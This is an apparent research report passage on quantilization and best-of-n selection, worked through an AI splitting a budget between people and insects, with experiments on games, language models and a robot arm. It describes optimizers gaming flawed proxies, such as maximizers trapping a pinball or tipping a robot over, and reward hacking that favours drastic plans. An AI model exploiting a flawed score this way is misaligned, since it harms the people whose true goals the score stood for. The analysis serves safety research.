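Even at q = 10⁻⁶, people keep about 86 percent of the resources. Each tenfold cut in q removes only 2.3 percent of people's remaining share, so q would have to fall to about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ before insects received half the budget on average.

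### When the size of the advantage matters

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, so these figures would be the same if a unit of resources yielded 1,000 times as much welfare when spent on insects as on people, instead of 10 times. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n also depends on scores only through their ranks. With this base distribution, best-of-10 gives insects 2.9 percent on average, whether the advantage is 10 times or 1,000 times.

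By contrast, an agent with a KL penalty of strength β = 1 multiplies the base probability of each plan by exp(U), where U is total welfare. At a 10-fold advantage, each extra percentage point for insects raises this factor by 9 percent, while the base density near zero falls by 63 percent, so the agent stays close to the human planners. At a 1,000-fold advantage, each extra point multiplies the factor by about 22,000, which outweighs the fall in base density until insects have about 90 percent.

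| Insects' advantage | 0.1-quantilizer, mean share | KL penalty with β = 1, mean share |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 100-fold | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| 200-fold | 3.3% | 50% |
| 1,000-fold | 3.3% | 90% |

The designers could bring the last figure back to 1.1 percent by making β 111 times larger, but only if they knew the insects' advantage. A fixed limit on the divergence, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) calls an "information budget", would avoid this problem because it determines how far the agent can raise the average x, whatever the advantage. As with the yayfly plan, though, the agent could use the whole budget on one rare plan.

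Magnitudes affect a quantilizer when outcomes are uncertain, because it ranks plans by expected welfare. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that insects feel anything, and that if they do, a unit of resources produces 10 times as much welfare for them as for people. The expected yield is then 0.1 units of welfare for insects and 1 unit for people. This reverses the ranking, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the tenth of plans that give insects least, and their mean share is 0.05 percent. If the advantage is 1,000-fold instead, the expected yield for insects is 10 units and their mean share returns to 3.3 percent, so a hundredfold increase that had no effect under certainty raises their share by a factor of about 60.

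Long shots can rise through the ranking in the same way. Suppose a plan spends 1 percent of the budget on breeding blissful flies, with a one in a thousand chance of success. If success yields 10,000 units of welfare per unit of resources, the plan's expected gain is 0.1, about what the same money would produce with ordinary insects. If success yields ten million, the expected gain is 100, and the plan outranks even giving the whole budget to ordinary insects. A large enough imagined payoff can therefore put almost any gamble at the top of the ranking, but the quantilizer can pick that gamble at most 1/q times as often as the planners would.

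### Adding a small chance of a drastic plan

The small shares in the first table depend on the thin tail of Beta(1, 99). Under this distribution, the probability that a planner would give insects more than 99 percent is 10⁻¹⁹⁸, and no evidence about people could justify a probability that low. Some planners are convinced utilitarians, some make mistakes, and a model of planners can go wrong in ways that planners do not.

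Suppose instead that the base distribution contains a drastic plan, x = 1, with a small probability ε, and follows Beta(1, 99) the rest of the time. The drastic plan has the highest total welfare, so it is always in the top fraction. The quantilizer keeps its full probability ε and rescales it by 1/q, which gives

P(drastic plan) = min(1, ε/q).

With ε = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| q | Chance of the drastic plan | Insects' mean share |
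|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.3% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

The averages hide large differences between outcomes. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer gives insects everything one time in ten and an average of 5.6 percent the rest of the time. Best-of-n is slightly less likely to return the drastic plan. It does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 1 percent for n = 10, 9.5 percent for n = 100 and 63 percent for n = 1,000.

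Here ε is the combined probability of all drastic plans. There may be a great many, and a trillion variants with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ each add up to 0.001. The formula gives the exact probability that the quantilizer picks a drastic plan if these plans outrank all others. If some rank lower, for instance because they are also bad for insects, it gives an upper bound.

The same arithmetic limits good plans that people rarely choose. Suppose 99.9 percent of human plans keep factory farms, and the remaining 0.1 percent, which close them, rank highest. A 0.1-quantilizer then closes the farms only 1 percent of the time. The limit applies equally to reforms and disasters, so what it protects depends on what is common in the base distribution.

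### Where the base distribution could come from

When MIRI announced quantilization, it warned that the method depends strongly on how designers specify the base distribution. A distribution based on human behaviour, MIRI's own example, would include the way people now treat animals. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year. It also cites surveys in which most adults would save a human stranger rather than a chimpanzee even if the human were no more intelligent. Ranking actions by impartial welfare works against these habits, but only as far as the ε/q formula allows.

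Records of past decisions are a poor guide to rare ones. If designers examine n independent decisions and find no drastic plan, they can be 95 percent confident that ε is below about 3/n. Carey's experiments with quantilizers used between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations of simple games. If the designers had that many allocation plans and none was drastic, ε could still be as high as 0.8 percent with the smaller set and 0.08 percent with the larger. At q = 0.1, the chance of a drastic plan could then be as high as 8 percent with the smaller set and 0.8 percent with the larger. Past planners also had limited powers. Nobody has been able to hand a continent over to purpose-bred flies, so the lack of such plans in the record is weak evidence of how often people would choose them if they could.

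A model that predicts a particular planner's choice with near certainty creates a different problem, because the base distribution then contains essentially one plan and the quantilizer has nothing to select from. Designers could get more variety by modelling many planners or by changing the order in which a planner sees the options, but they would then be deciding which kinds of variation count as normal.

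Vetted policies would give designers more control. A panel could, for example, approve 200 plans and give each the same probability. The plans would reflect the panel's views on how animals may be treated, so a panel without anyone who takes insects seriously would probably approve few plans that help them much. The panel can inspect every plan, and ε is zero for any kind of drastic plan that it recognizes and removes. If the panel overlooked the drastic effects of a single plan, that plan would have a base probability of 0.5 percent. If it also ranked first, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose it 5 percent of the time, and a 0.005-quantilizer would always choose it.

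The panel can be wrong about some plans. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare a trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is still very likely to be safe. A short list limits the system because it can never do better than the best entry, but a longer list takes more work to vet.

#### A model trained on human text

Designers can sample far more plans from language models than a panel could write, and at little expense. But the base distribution would then reflect the models' mixed attitudes to animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognized 86 percent as speciesist but called only 34 percent morally wrong.

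Their other tests gave more mixed results. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes, seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, compared with about 3.6 for a sample of Americans. But when only one of two sinking boats could be saved, the models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than people showed. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental capacities and medicine could save only one of them, the models expressed no preference. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh cognitive capacity more than species. A base distribution with that tendency would probably contain few plans that favour insects, though these tests mostly concern larger animals and provide little direct evidence about insects.

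The wording of the prompt also affects the limit. In a short post, Carey describes language models as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. Suppose the prompt introduces "the plan that did most for all sentient beings", and one document in ten thousand begins that way. The prompted model could already make a drastic plan 10,000 times as likely as it is in human writing in general. Picking from the best tenth of the model's plans could raise that to 100,000 times. Designers should therefore estimate ε for the model with its actual prompt, not for people or human text as a whole.

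Counting draws works poorly for estimating very small probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n draws will almost always contain no example of an event whose probability is well below 1/n. The estimate is then zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

One remedy is importance sampling. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply it to a small model that writes children's stories. They sample from altered versions of the model that produce the rare kind of text more often, then correct for the alteration. The same method might be used to estimate how often a model proposes drastic plans. Suppose the altered model makes each drastic plan 100,000 times as likely, and a tenth of its plans are drastic. Each drastic plan then gets a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimated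 share of drastic plans in the original model is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in a million.

Dorman and colleagues produce the altered samples by repeatedly cutting a story at some point, letting a model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result according to a rule that favours rare stories. They warn that events too unlikely to turn up in testing can still occur when huge numbers of people use a model. They also note that developers often make bad outputs rare only late in training, so an estimate of ε for a freshly trained model may not apply to the finished one.

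*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the Beta(1, 99) example, one plan in ten gives insects more than 2.3 percent, and one in ten of those gives them more than 4.5 percent. After six such steps, the product of the estimates is 10⁻⁶, although each step only has to find events with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method discards the samples below the threshold, copies the survivors, and alters the copies slightly so that they differ. It works on a language model's internal activations because searches through input text often fail to find the rarest events.

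In their tests, they estimated how often a particular word fragment would be the top prediction of models with one to four layers. Recognizing a plan that would end with insects owning everything is much harder. Their advice on errors still applies to allocation, though. They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable when auditing for catastrophic risks. Designers who think ε is ten times higher than it is will choose a needlessly large q, while if they think it is ten times lower, drastic plans will be ten times as likely as they intended.

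#### Doing nothing

A base distribution that contained only "do nothing" would leave the quantilizer no choice at any q. A usable one would give small changes a high probability and large changes a low one. This requires a measure of a change's size, and the closest work is on AI systems that avoid side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proposes penalizing an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. In Turner's experiments, this penalty led to cautious behaviour even when those goals were randomly generated. Designers could use the penalty to build a base distribution by assigning lower probabilities to plans with higher penalties.

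Such a distribution would favour the present treatment of animals, good or bad. It would make exterminating a bee species unlikely if doing so closed off many options, but it would not make a plan less likely for leaving billions of animals in miserable conditions if every option stayed open. Designers would know the formula for each plan's probability, which makes ε easier to calculate than with human planners. They would still have to add up the probabilities of all the drastic plans, including those that look like small changes by the chosen measure.

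### Choosing q

With an estimate of ε, designers can start from the highest chance of a drastic plan they are willing to accept, p, and require

q ≥ ε/p.

If the designers examine 30,000 plans without finding a drastic one, they can take ε to be at most about 10⁻⁴. To keep the chance of a drastic plan below one in a thousand, they then need a q of at least 0.1. If ε is instead 0.001 and they want p to be one in ten thousand, the formula gives a q of 10, but q cannot exceed 1. Even copying the planners outright would be too risky in that case, so the designers would need a better base distribution.

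Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar rule based on how much the objective overestimates plans. If the objective's average error over the trusted distribution is at most c, and the designers can accept an average overestimate of r, they can set q = c/r. For example, an average error of 0.009 units of welfare and a tolerance of 0.09 give q = 0.1. Demski and Garrabrant then ask how anyone would estimate c or decide on r.

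Jeremy Gillen's post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* tries to remove the need to choose a tolerance. Gillen argues that designers do not know the cost function or how much cost is too much, but can measure how well their objective works in ordinary cases. The proposal has five steps:

1. People rate examples of good and bad outcomes, and the system learns a range of plausible utilities for each plan, with probabilities, instead of a single score.
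2. The designers test these predictions on examples they had held back. This gives a generalization bound, a limit on the average error over ordinary plans.
3. For any way of choosing plans, they work out how much the error could grow. If no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, the limit on average error grows by roughly the same factor.
4. They consider every utility function that fits within the enlarged limit, and find the one that rates this way of choosing worst.
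5. They adopt the way of choosing whose worst rating is highest.

The result is often a quantilizer. In some of Gillen's examples, the system also avoids the highest-scoring plans because their estimated scores are too noisy to trust. As the objective becomes more reliable, the system optimizes harder.

In a simpler version, which Gillen credits to Taylor, the designers know only that the objective differs from the true value by at most k on average over the base distribution. The best choice is then always a quantilizer, and the budget model shows which one. Without drastic plans, a quantilizer's expected welfare is 10 − 8.91 × q^(1/99). Errors could take away up to k/q of that, so the designers choose the q that makes

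10 − 8.91 × q^(1/99) − k/q

as large as possible. The answer is q = (k/0.09)^0.99, up to a maximum of 1. An average error of 0.0009 units gives a q of about 0.01, an error of 0.009 gives about 0.1, and with an error of 0.09 or more the system should just copy the planners. An all-human world has a welfare of 1 here, so the objective has to be accurate to within a few percent of that before any optimization is worthwhile.

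This method makes the size of the insects' advantage matter again. If the advantage is 1,000-fold and the average error is still 0.009, the best q falls from about 0.1 to just under 0.001. At that q, if the base distribution has ε = 0.001, the quantilizer is certain to choose the drastic plan. The ranking of plans has not changed, but the larger apparent gain seems to justify more risk. If the error grew in proportion to the gain, q would stay at about 0.1. Proportional growth would be a reasonable assumption if most of the error came from the insects' moral weight. If the error came instead from overlooking something valuable about human communities, it might not grow at all, and the method would lead to optimizing about a hundred times harder.

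It is also unclear how anyone would measure k for an impartial welfare objective. Gillen's tests on held-back examples make sense when people can recognize a good result, such as a solved maths problem, but nobody can look up the true welfare of a moth. The people rating the examples would have to supply a moral weight, so the test would measure agreement with their opinions. A classical utilitarian who trusts the welfare estimates would put k near zero, while someone who sees little value in a world of happy gnats might put it high enough to rule out optimization altogether. These two people could disagree about q even if they agreed on every fact about insects.

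Error bounds can be very loose, too. Gillen cites one that puts a handwritten-digit classifier's error at no more than about 16 percent, when the true figure is around 1.8 percent. Since q is almost proportional to k in the budget model, a bound nine times too high makes q about nine times too large. The system would then be more cautious than it needs to be and gain less than it could.

Gui and colleagues offer a more practical test for best-of-n, where 1/n roughly corresponds to q. People or automatic checks first establish how good a set of answers really is. Designers use half of this data to check whether the highest-scoring answers are worse than average and, if so, to choose a limit on n. They use the other half to check that the limit helps. On real sets of answers, Gui and colleagues found such failures only in code generation, and held-out data reliably predicted where a limit would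 help. But a flaw confined to the top thousandth of answers has little effect until n approaches 1,000, and testing on a set of answers can't establish that an n larger than the set is safe. Part of their data has 32 answers per prompt, and a test with 32 plans per problem would probably miss a drastic plan with ε = 0.001.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses only reward scores to estimate the risk of drawing too many answers. Its stopping rule is meant for problems where the scores of right and wrong answers form separate groups. Allocations have no known right answers to check against, and an extreme allocation gets the highest welfare score whether or not it is a mistake. Designers would not have to choose q if the system adjusted it while learning, but *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an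 open question the conditions under which this could work.

Designers will be tempted to lower q, whatever value they start with. Demski and Garrabrant describe the accepted level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A reader of Gillen's post made a similar objection, and Gillen replied that people might be less inclined to tamper with a q that came from theory than with one picked by hand. In the example with ε = 0.001, a team that cut q from 0.1 to 0.01 would see higher welfare scores. If it then tried ten plans, it would have about a one in three chance of seeing nothing drastic. That result might encourage the team to cut q again to 0.001, and the next plan would then give insects everything.

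## When the quantilizer's guarantee holds, and what experiments show

At q = 0.01, a quantilizer can make any plan, including a harmful one, up to 100 times as likely as it was among human planners. Jessica Taylor used this limit on probabilities to derive a limit on expected harm. That limit's usefulness for a welfare objective depends on what the objective fails to count, especially on whether the uncounted effects are always harms.

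### The guarantee and its proof

Let C(a) be the hidden harm of action a, meaning harm that the action does and the objective fails to count. If C(a) is never negative and its average over the base distribution is at most k, then a q-quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most k/q. Designers can use this bound without knowing C(a) for any particular action. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's result, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that.

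The proof starts from the cap on probabilities, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by C(a) preserves the inequality because C(a) is never negative. Adding up over all actions then gives

Σ Q(a) C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) C(a) ≤ k/q.

If an action's true value is its utility minus its hidden cost, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected utility minus k/q.

Under these assumptions, no strategy with a worst-case expected cost of at most k/q gets more expected utility than a quantilizer. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as the base distribution does, and all the hidden cost falls on that action, its expected cost can reach t × k. So a strategy can keep its worst case at k/q only if it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. The strategy that gets the most utility within that cap is a quantilizer, which gives the best action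 as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

A strategy that might take an action with a base probability of zero has no guarantee, because that action could do unlimited harm without adding anything to k. Carey points out that this affects systems that pick the action with the best weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour. When the options form a continuum, like the insects' share x, every exact value has a base probability of zero.

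The bound is often far too pessimistic because it allows for all the hidden cost falling on plans the quantilizer selects. In the worked allocation, human planners give insects 1 percent on average and a 0.01-quantilizer gives them 5.5 percent. If hidden cost is proportional to x, the insects' share, the expected hidden cost under the quantilizer is 5.5 times what it is under human planners, well below the 100 times that the bound allows.

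The guarantee is also relative to the base distribution the designers actually use. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that designers who sample from a language model lose the formal guarantee about how bad an action can be compared with normal human actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the same assumptions to sequences of choices.

### How small the hidden cost has to be

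Copying the planners has a guarantee too. Its expected true value is at least E_D[U] − k, where E_D[U] is average utility under the base distribution. Quantilizing has the better guarantee only if its gain in utility exceeds the extra hidden cost it risks:

E_Q[U] − E_D[U] > k/q − k, or k < (E_Q[U] − E_D[U]) / (1/q − 1).

In the worked allocation, where an all-human world has a welfare of 1, copying the planners yields 1.09 on average, and a quantilizer yields 10 − 8.91 × q^(1/99). At q = 0.01, the quantilizer yields 1.495, a gain of 0.405, and dividing that gain by 99 gives a threshold of 0.0041. At q = 0.1, the gain is 0.205, and dividing it by 9 gives a threshold of 0.023.

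| q | Expected welfare | Gain over copying | Quantilizing has the better guarantee if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.152 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 1.295 | 0.205 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 0.405 | 0.0041 |
| 0.001 | 1.691 | 0.601 | 0.0006 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.251 | 1.161 | 0.0000012 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds about 0.2 to expected welfare but allows ten times as much hidden harm. If the budget is what now supports 8 billion people, a k of 0.0041 equals the welfare of 33 million of them. This allowance may be tight, because it has to cover everything the objective overlooks in an average human plan.

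These thresholds are break-even points, and designers who know k can choose q to get a better guarantee. With k = 0.004, a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees 1.095 and copying guarantees 1.086, but a quantilizer with q = 0.046 guarantees 1.28.

The guarantee is about an average, so it can hold despite a substantial chance of disaster. Suppose the base distribution contains a drastic plan, x = 1, with a probability of 0.001. The objective scores this plan at 10, but the resulting world is worth nothing, so the plan's hidden cost is 10. If no other plan has a hidden cost, k is 0.01. A 0.01-quantilizer then has an expected score of 2.35 and a guarantee of 2.35 − 1 = 1.35, which is better than the 1.09 from copying. But it also has a one in ten chance of producing the worthless world. Designers who find that unacceptable need a separate limit on the chance of a drastic plan, such as the rule q ≥ ε/p.

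### When the uncounted effects can be good

Taylor's result assumes that the objective omits only harms. Carey considers an objective that also omits benefits, so each action has an uncounted value that may be positive or negative. The designers assume only that this value averages at least −k over the base distribution. The best available guarantee then depends on how large the harms and benefits can be.

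| What the objective leaves out | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Harms only | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q |
| Harms, and benefits of at most b | Quantilizing | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1/q − 1)b |
| Harms of at most L, and unlimited benefits | Maximizing or copying, whichever guarantees more | max U − L, or E_D[U] − k |
| Unlimited harms and benefits | Copying | E_D[U] − k |

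In the first two rows, the best choice may be q = 1, which is the same as copying, if k is large.

Uncounted benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset harms in the average. Suppose 99 percent of human plans each have an uncounted benefit of 0.004, and the 1 percent that score highest each have an uncounted harm of 0.396. The average is zero, so k is zero and the planners look harmless. But a 0.01-quantilizer picks only from the harmful 1 percent, and the harm of 0.396 cancels nearly all of its 0.405 gain. In general, the thresholds in the previous table apply to k + b, not k alone.

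Suppose benefits are unlimited but harms have a limit L. The quantilizer never picks plans below its cutoff, so in the worst case those plans have all the uncounted benefits and every plan it does pick has the maximum harm. Its guarantee is then only E_Q[U] − L. A maximizer risks the same L but has higher utility. In the worked allocation, maximizing means giving insects everything, which guarantees 10 − L, while copying guarantees 1.09 − k. Maximizing therefore has the best guarantee whenever L is less than about 9.

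If uncounted harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from the base distribution removes the guarantee. A strategy that doesn't copy the planners exactly takes some action more often than they do and another less often. The first action could cause a huge uncounted harm and the second a huge uncounted benefit, in proportions that cancel out under the base distribution. The strategy would then get more of the harm and less of the benefit, and there is no limit to how much it could lose, whether q is 0.01 or 0.99.

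### Which case fits an impartial welfare objective

The answer depends partly on what someone thinks the objective leaves out. If they worry only that a welfare total omits the value of human knowledge or existing communities, the uncounted effects of moving resources to insects would probably be harmful. Taylor's case would then be a reasonable model, though a plan might still help a community in ways nobody had counted.

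For a classical utilitarian, the uncounted effects are those the system fails to predict, and the largest are likely to be side effects on wild animals. Draining a marsh or planting a different crop changes how many insects live and die, and it is unclear whether a larger population is better or worse.

Even a small side effect of this kind can be large compared with human welfare. If each insect counts for one millionth as much as a human, the insects now alive together count for 1,250 times as much as humanity. If insect lives are also about as good or bad, in proportion to that weighting, as human lives are good, a change of one part in 100,000 in total insect welfare is worth 0.0125 of total human welfare, three times the threshold for q = 0.01.

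The uncounted effects are limited, because the number of insects on Earth is finite. But with L at around 1,250, maximizing guarantees no more than −1,240, and a b of that size also makes the second row of the table useless. In practice, then, an objective that covers open land but leaves out effects on wild insects belongs in the last row, where only copying has a useful guarantee. That guarantee is only that the system will do no worse, on average, than the planners would have done, so copying can still have terrible uncounted effects if the planners' own choices have them.

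Designers could recover Taylor's case if they could limit the average harm without subtracting any benefits from it. Suppose each human plan is equally likely to raise or lower the welfare of wild insects by one part in 100,000. Each plan then has an even chance of doing 0.0125 of harm, so the average harm is 0.00625. This is too much for q = 0.01 but acceptable for q = 0.1. If the side effects are ten times larger, the average harm is 0.0625, which is too much for either. Such figures are hard to establish, because nobody can forecast a land-use plan's effect on the world's insects to one part in 10,000.

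Adding wild insects to the objective would count effects that it otherwise leaves out, but forecasts of those effects would then dominate the ranking. A forecast error of one part in 1,000 would change a plan's score by 1.25, as much as moving 14 percent of the budget to insects. The top-ranked plans would mostly be ones whose benefits the system had overestimated. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and counting wild insects could easily cause this.

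Restricting the system's task is more promising. Plans for heating and feeding an enclosed insect farm affect far fewer wild animals than plans for a region's farmland, so k and b could both be small. Taylor suggested a similar idea, "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which designers specify a restricted domain where the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall.

### Quantilizers in three games

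No published experiment has quantilized a welfare objective. The available evidence comes from simple games, language models and simulated robots. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI alignment researchers, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

In 2019, Carey published tests of quantilizers on modified versions of three standard games. In each game, the agent received a proxy score that differed from the true score.

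| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far to the right the car is | Higher for finishing sooner | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a hopping robot leans forward | Time before the episode ends, plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
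| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the top fraction q of the human demonstrations, ranked by proxy score, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared the quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

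In all three games, the maximizers achieved high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilizers achieved higher true scores than the maximizers. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, while quantilizers with a larger q did about as well as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Of the three games, Taylor's theorem covers only Video Pinball, because its uncounted value can only be a penalty. But the theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's agents only approximated one from a limited number of examples. The top 1 percent of the demonstrations is about 38 examples in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not even consistently raise the proxy score, which suggests that the agents did not learn to play like the best human players.

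Results on Hopper may have been better because people who leaned the robot further forward also tended to score higher by the true measure. This relationship no longer held when the maximizer went far beyond anything people did. The corresponding question for welfare is whether the highest-scoring human plans are actually better than the rest. Designers could partly check this before building anything by asking experts to assess a sample of ordinary and high-scoring plans without seeing the scores.

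### When more candidates make things worse

Best-of-n sampling has received far more testing, because developers use it with language models. It suffers from the winner's curse. The answer it returns is often one whose score is too high, just as the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), describes a similar pattern in training, where high scores go with real quality early on, but strong optimization favours unusual outputs that the evaluator cannot judge well.

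Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where more optimization starts to reduce true reward. To illustrate this with the worked allocation, suppose again that one human plan in a thousand is drastic, and that the objective gives it a score of 10 although it is worth nothing.

| n | Chance of the drastic plan | Average score | Average true welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
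| 10 | 1.0% | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| 61 | 5.9% | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.93 | 0.61 |

True welfare peaks at n = 61, while the score keeps rising. Someone who thinks the drastic plan really is worth 10 would see no peak, because for them the score and the true welfare are the same.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. For best-of-n, this is correct if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, but the theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 40th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 0.1 percent. The chance of getting a good answer rises from 50 percent with one draw to 67 percent with three, falls to 5 percent with 45, and rises again to 63 percent with 1,000. Tests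 at moderate values of n therefore cannot establish what happens at much larger values.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the proxy so that, among the top-scoring answers, a higher score meant lower quality. True reward eventually fell as n grew. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 percent of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

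A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A larger reward model supplied the true scores, and smaller ones, trained on its preferences with varying amounts of noise, acted as proxies. The researchers could tune the methods to stop near the peak when true reward rose and then fell with more optimization. If a proxy disagreed with the true scores throughout, the best setting was not to optimize at all. Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, needs true scores for a sample of answers, which nobody has for insect welfare.

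### Rare errors and common errors

The number of samples at which selection becomes harmful depends on where the scoring errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates that number exactly for a system with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
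| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The base system's average true reward is 0.3085. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises this average to a peak of about 0.68 at n = 8. The average then declines towards 0.10 as best-of-n selects output e more often, and it is below the base system's by n = 100. Under proxy B, best-of-n lowers the average from the start, because it increasingly favours output a.

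Wahi does not test a quantilizer, but we can calculate how one would perform from the same figures. Under proxy A, a 0.2-quantilizer keeps outputs c, d and e and earns 0.79, more than best-of-n at its peak. At q = 0.04 it keeps only d and e and earns 0.36, and at q = 0.005 it earns 0.10. Under proxy B, any quantilizer with a q of 0.5 or less always picks output a and earns nothing.

This difference enters Taylor's guarantee through k. The average uncounted harm in the base distribution is about 0.023 for proxy A and 0.45 for proxy B. A quantilizer can protect against serious errors that are rare among ordinary plans, but it gives little protection against common ones. If most human plans do not account for some large harm to animals and the objective doesn't either, choosing more carefully among those plans will not fix the problem.

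### A simulated robot with a flawed judge

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm that handled household objects while avoiding obstacles and human hands. At each decision, a model proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately introduced one of three errors into this simulator: object positions were wrong, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction, the arm responded too weakly, or it responded too strongly. They ran 60 test cases ten times each under every condition.

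Averaged over all the cases and errors, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for an accurate simulator. Safety violations fell from 10.3 to 4.5 percent with the accurate simulator, but only to 9.1 percent with the flawed ones.

Some tasks went much worse, and Khattar and colleagues selected several of them to illustrate the effect. In a group of tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded more strongly in the simulator than in reality, the rate of safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75. In a task that involved moving a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

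The system could select an unsafe action in two ways. Either the simulator predicted the violation but progress on the task outweighed it in the score, or the simulator missed the violation. When object positions were noisy, the number of decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, even when the system rejected every action it predicted to be unsafe. No filter that relies on the simulator's predictions can catch these cases.

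A system with a welfare objective could choose an extreme allocation in either of two ways. It might correctly predict that people will lose nearly everything and judge that the gain to insects outweighs this, so better predictions would not change its choice. Or it might wrongly predict that people will be fine. A rule that rejects any plan predicted to leave people with less than some minimum would stop the first kind of plan but not the second, and the second would become more common as selection grew stronger.

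Soft selection, which chooses at random but favours higher scores, helped modestly. With 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it was too strong. Violations fell by 2 to 3 percentage points in both cases. With noisy positions, safe completion rose only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent. These are the best results from four degrees of softness, and no single degree was best in every case. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so if the episodes are independent, the standard error of a difference is nearly 3 points. The gains of just over 4 points are therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

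### Language models that share out a budget

The tests in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) closely resemble the allocation problem. Two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had to manage simple quantities over 100 steps. In one task, a model divided up to 10 units per step between two objectives and saw its rewards after every step. Each objective had diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to keep them balanced.

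Both models often began with a balanced division and then gave everything to one objective. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by splitting the units 3 to 7 and soon tried even splits. By step 11 it was giving all 10 units to the first objective, and it was still doing so at step 100, when the first objective's total had reached 1,076 and the second's had stayed at 154. An explicit hint to balance the two improved results considerably, but in some runs the models still ended up giving everything to one objective.

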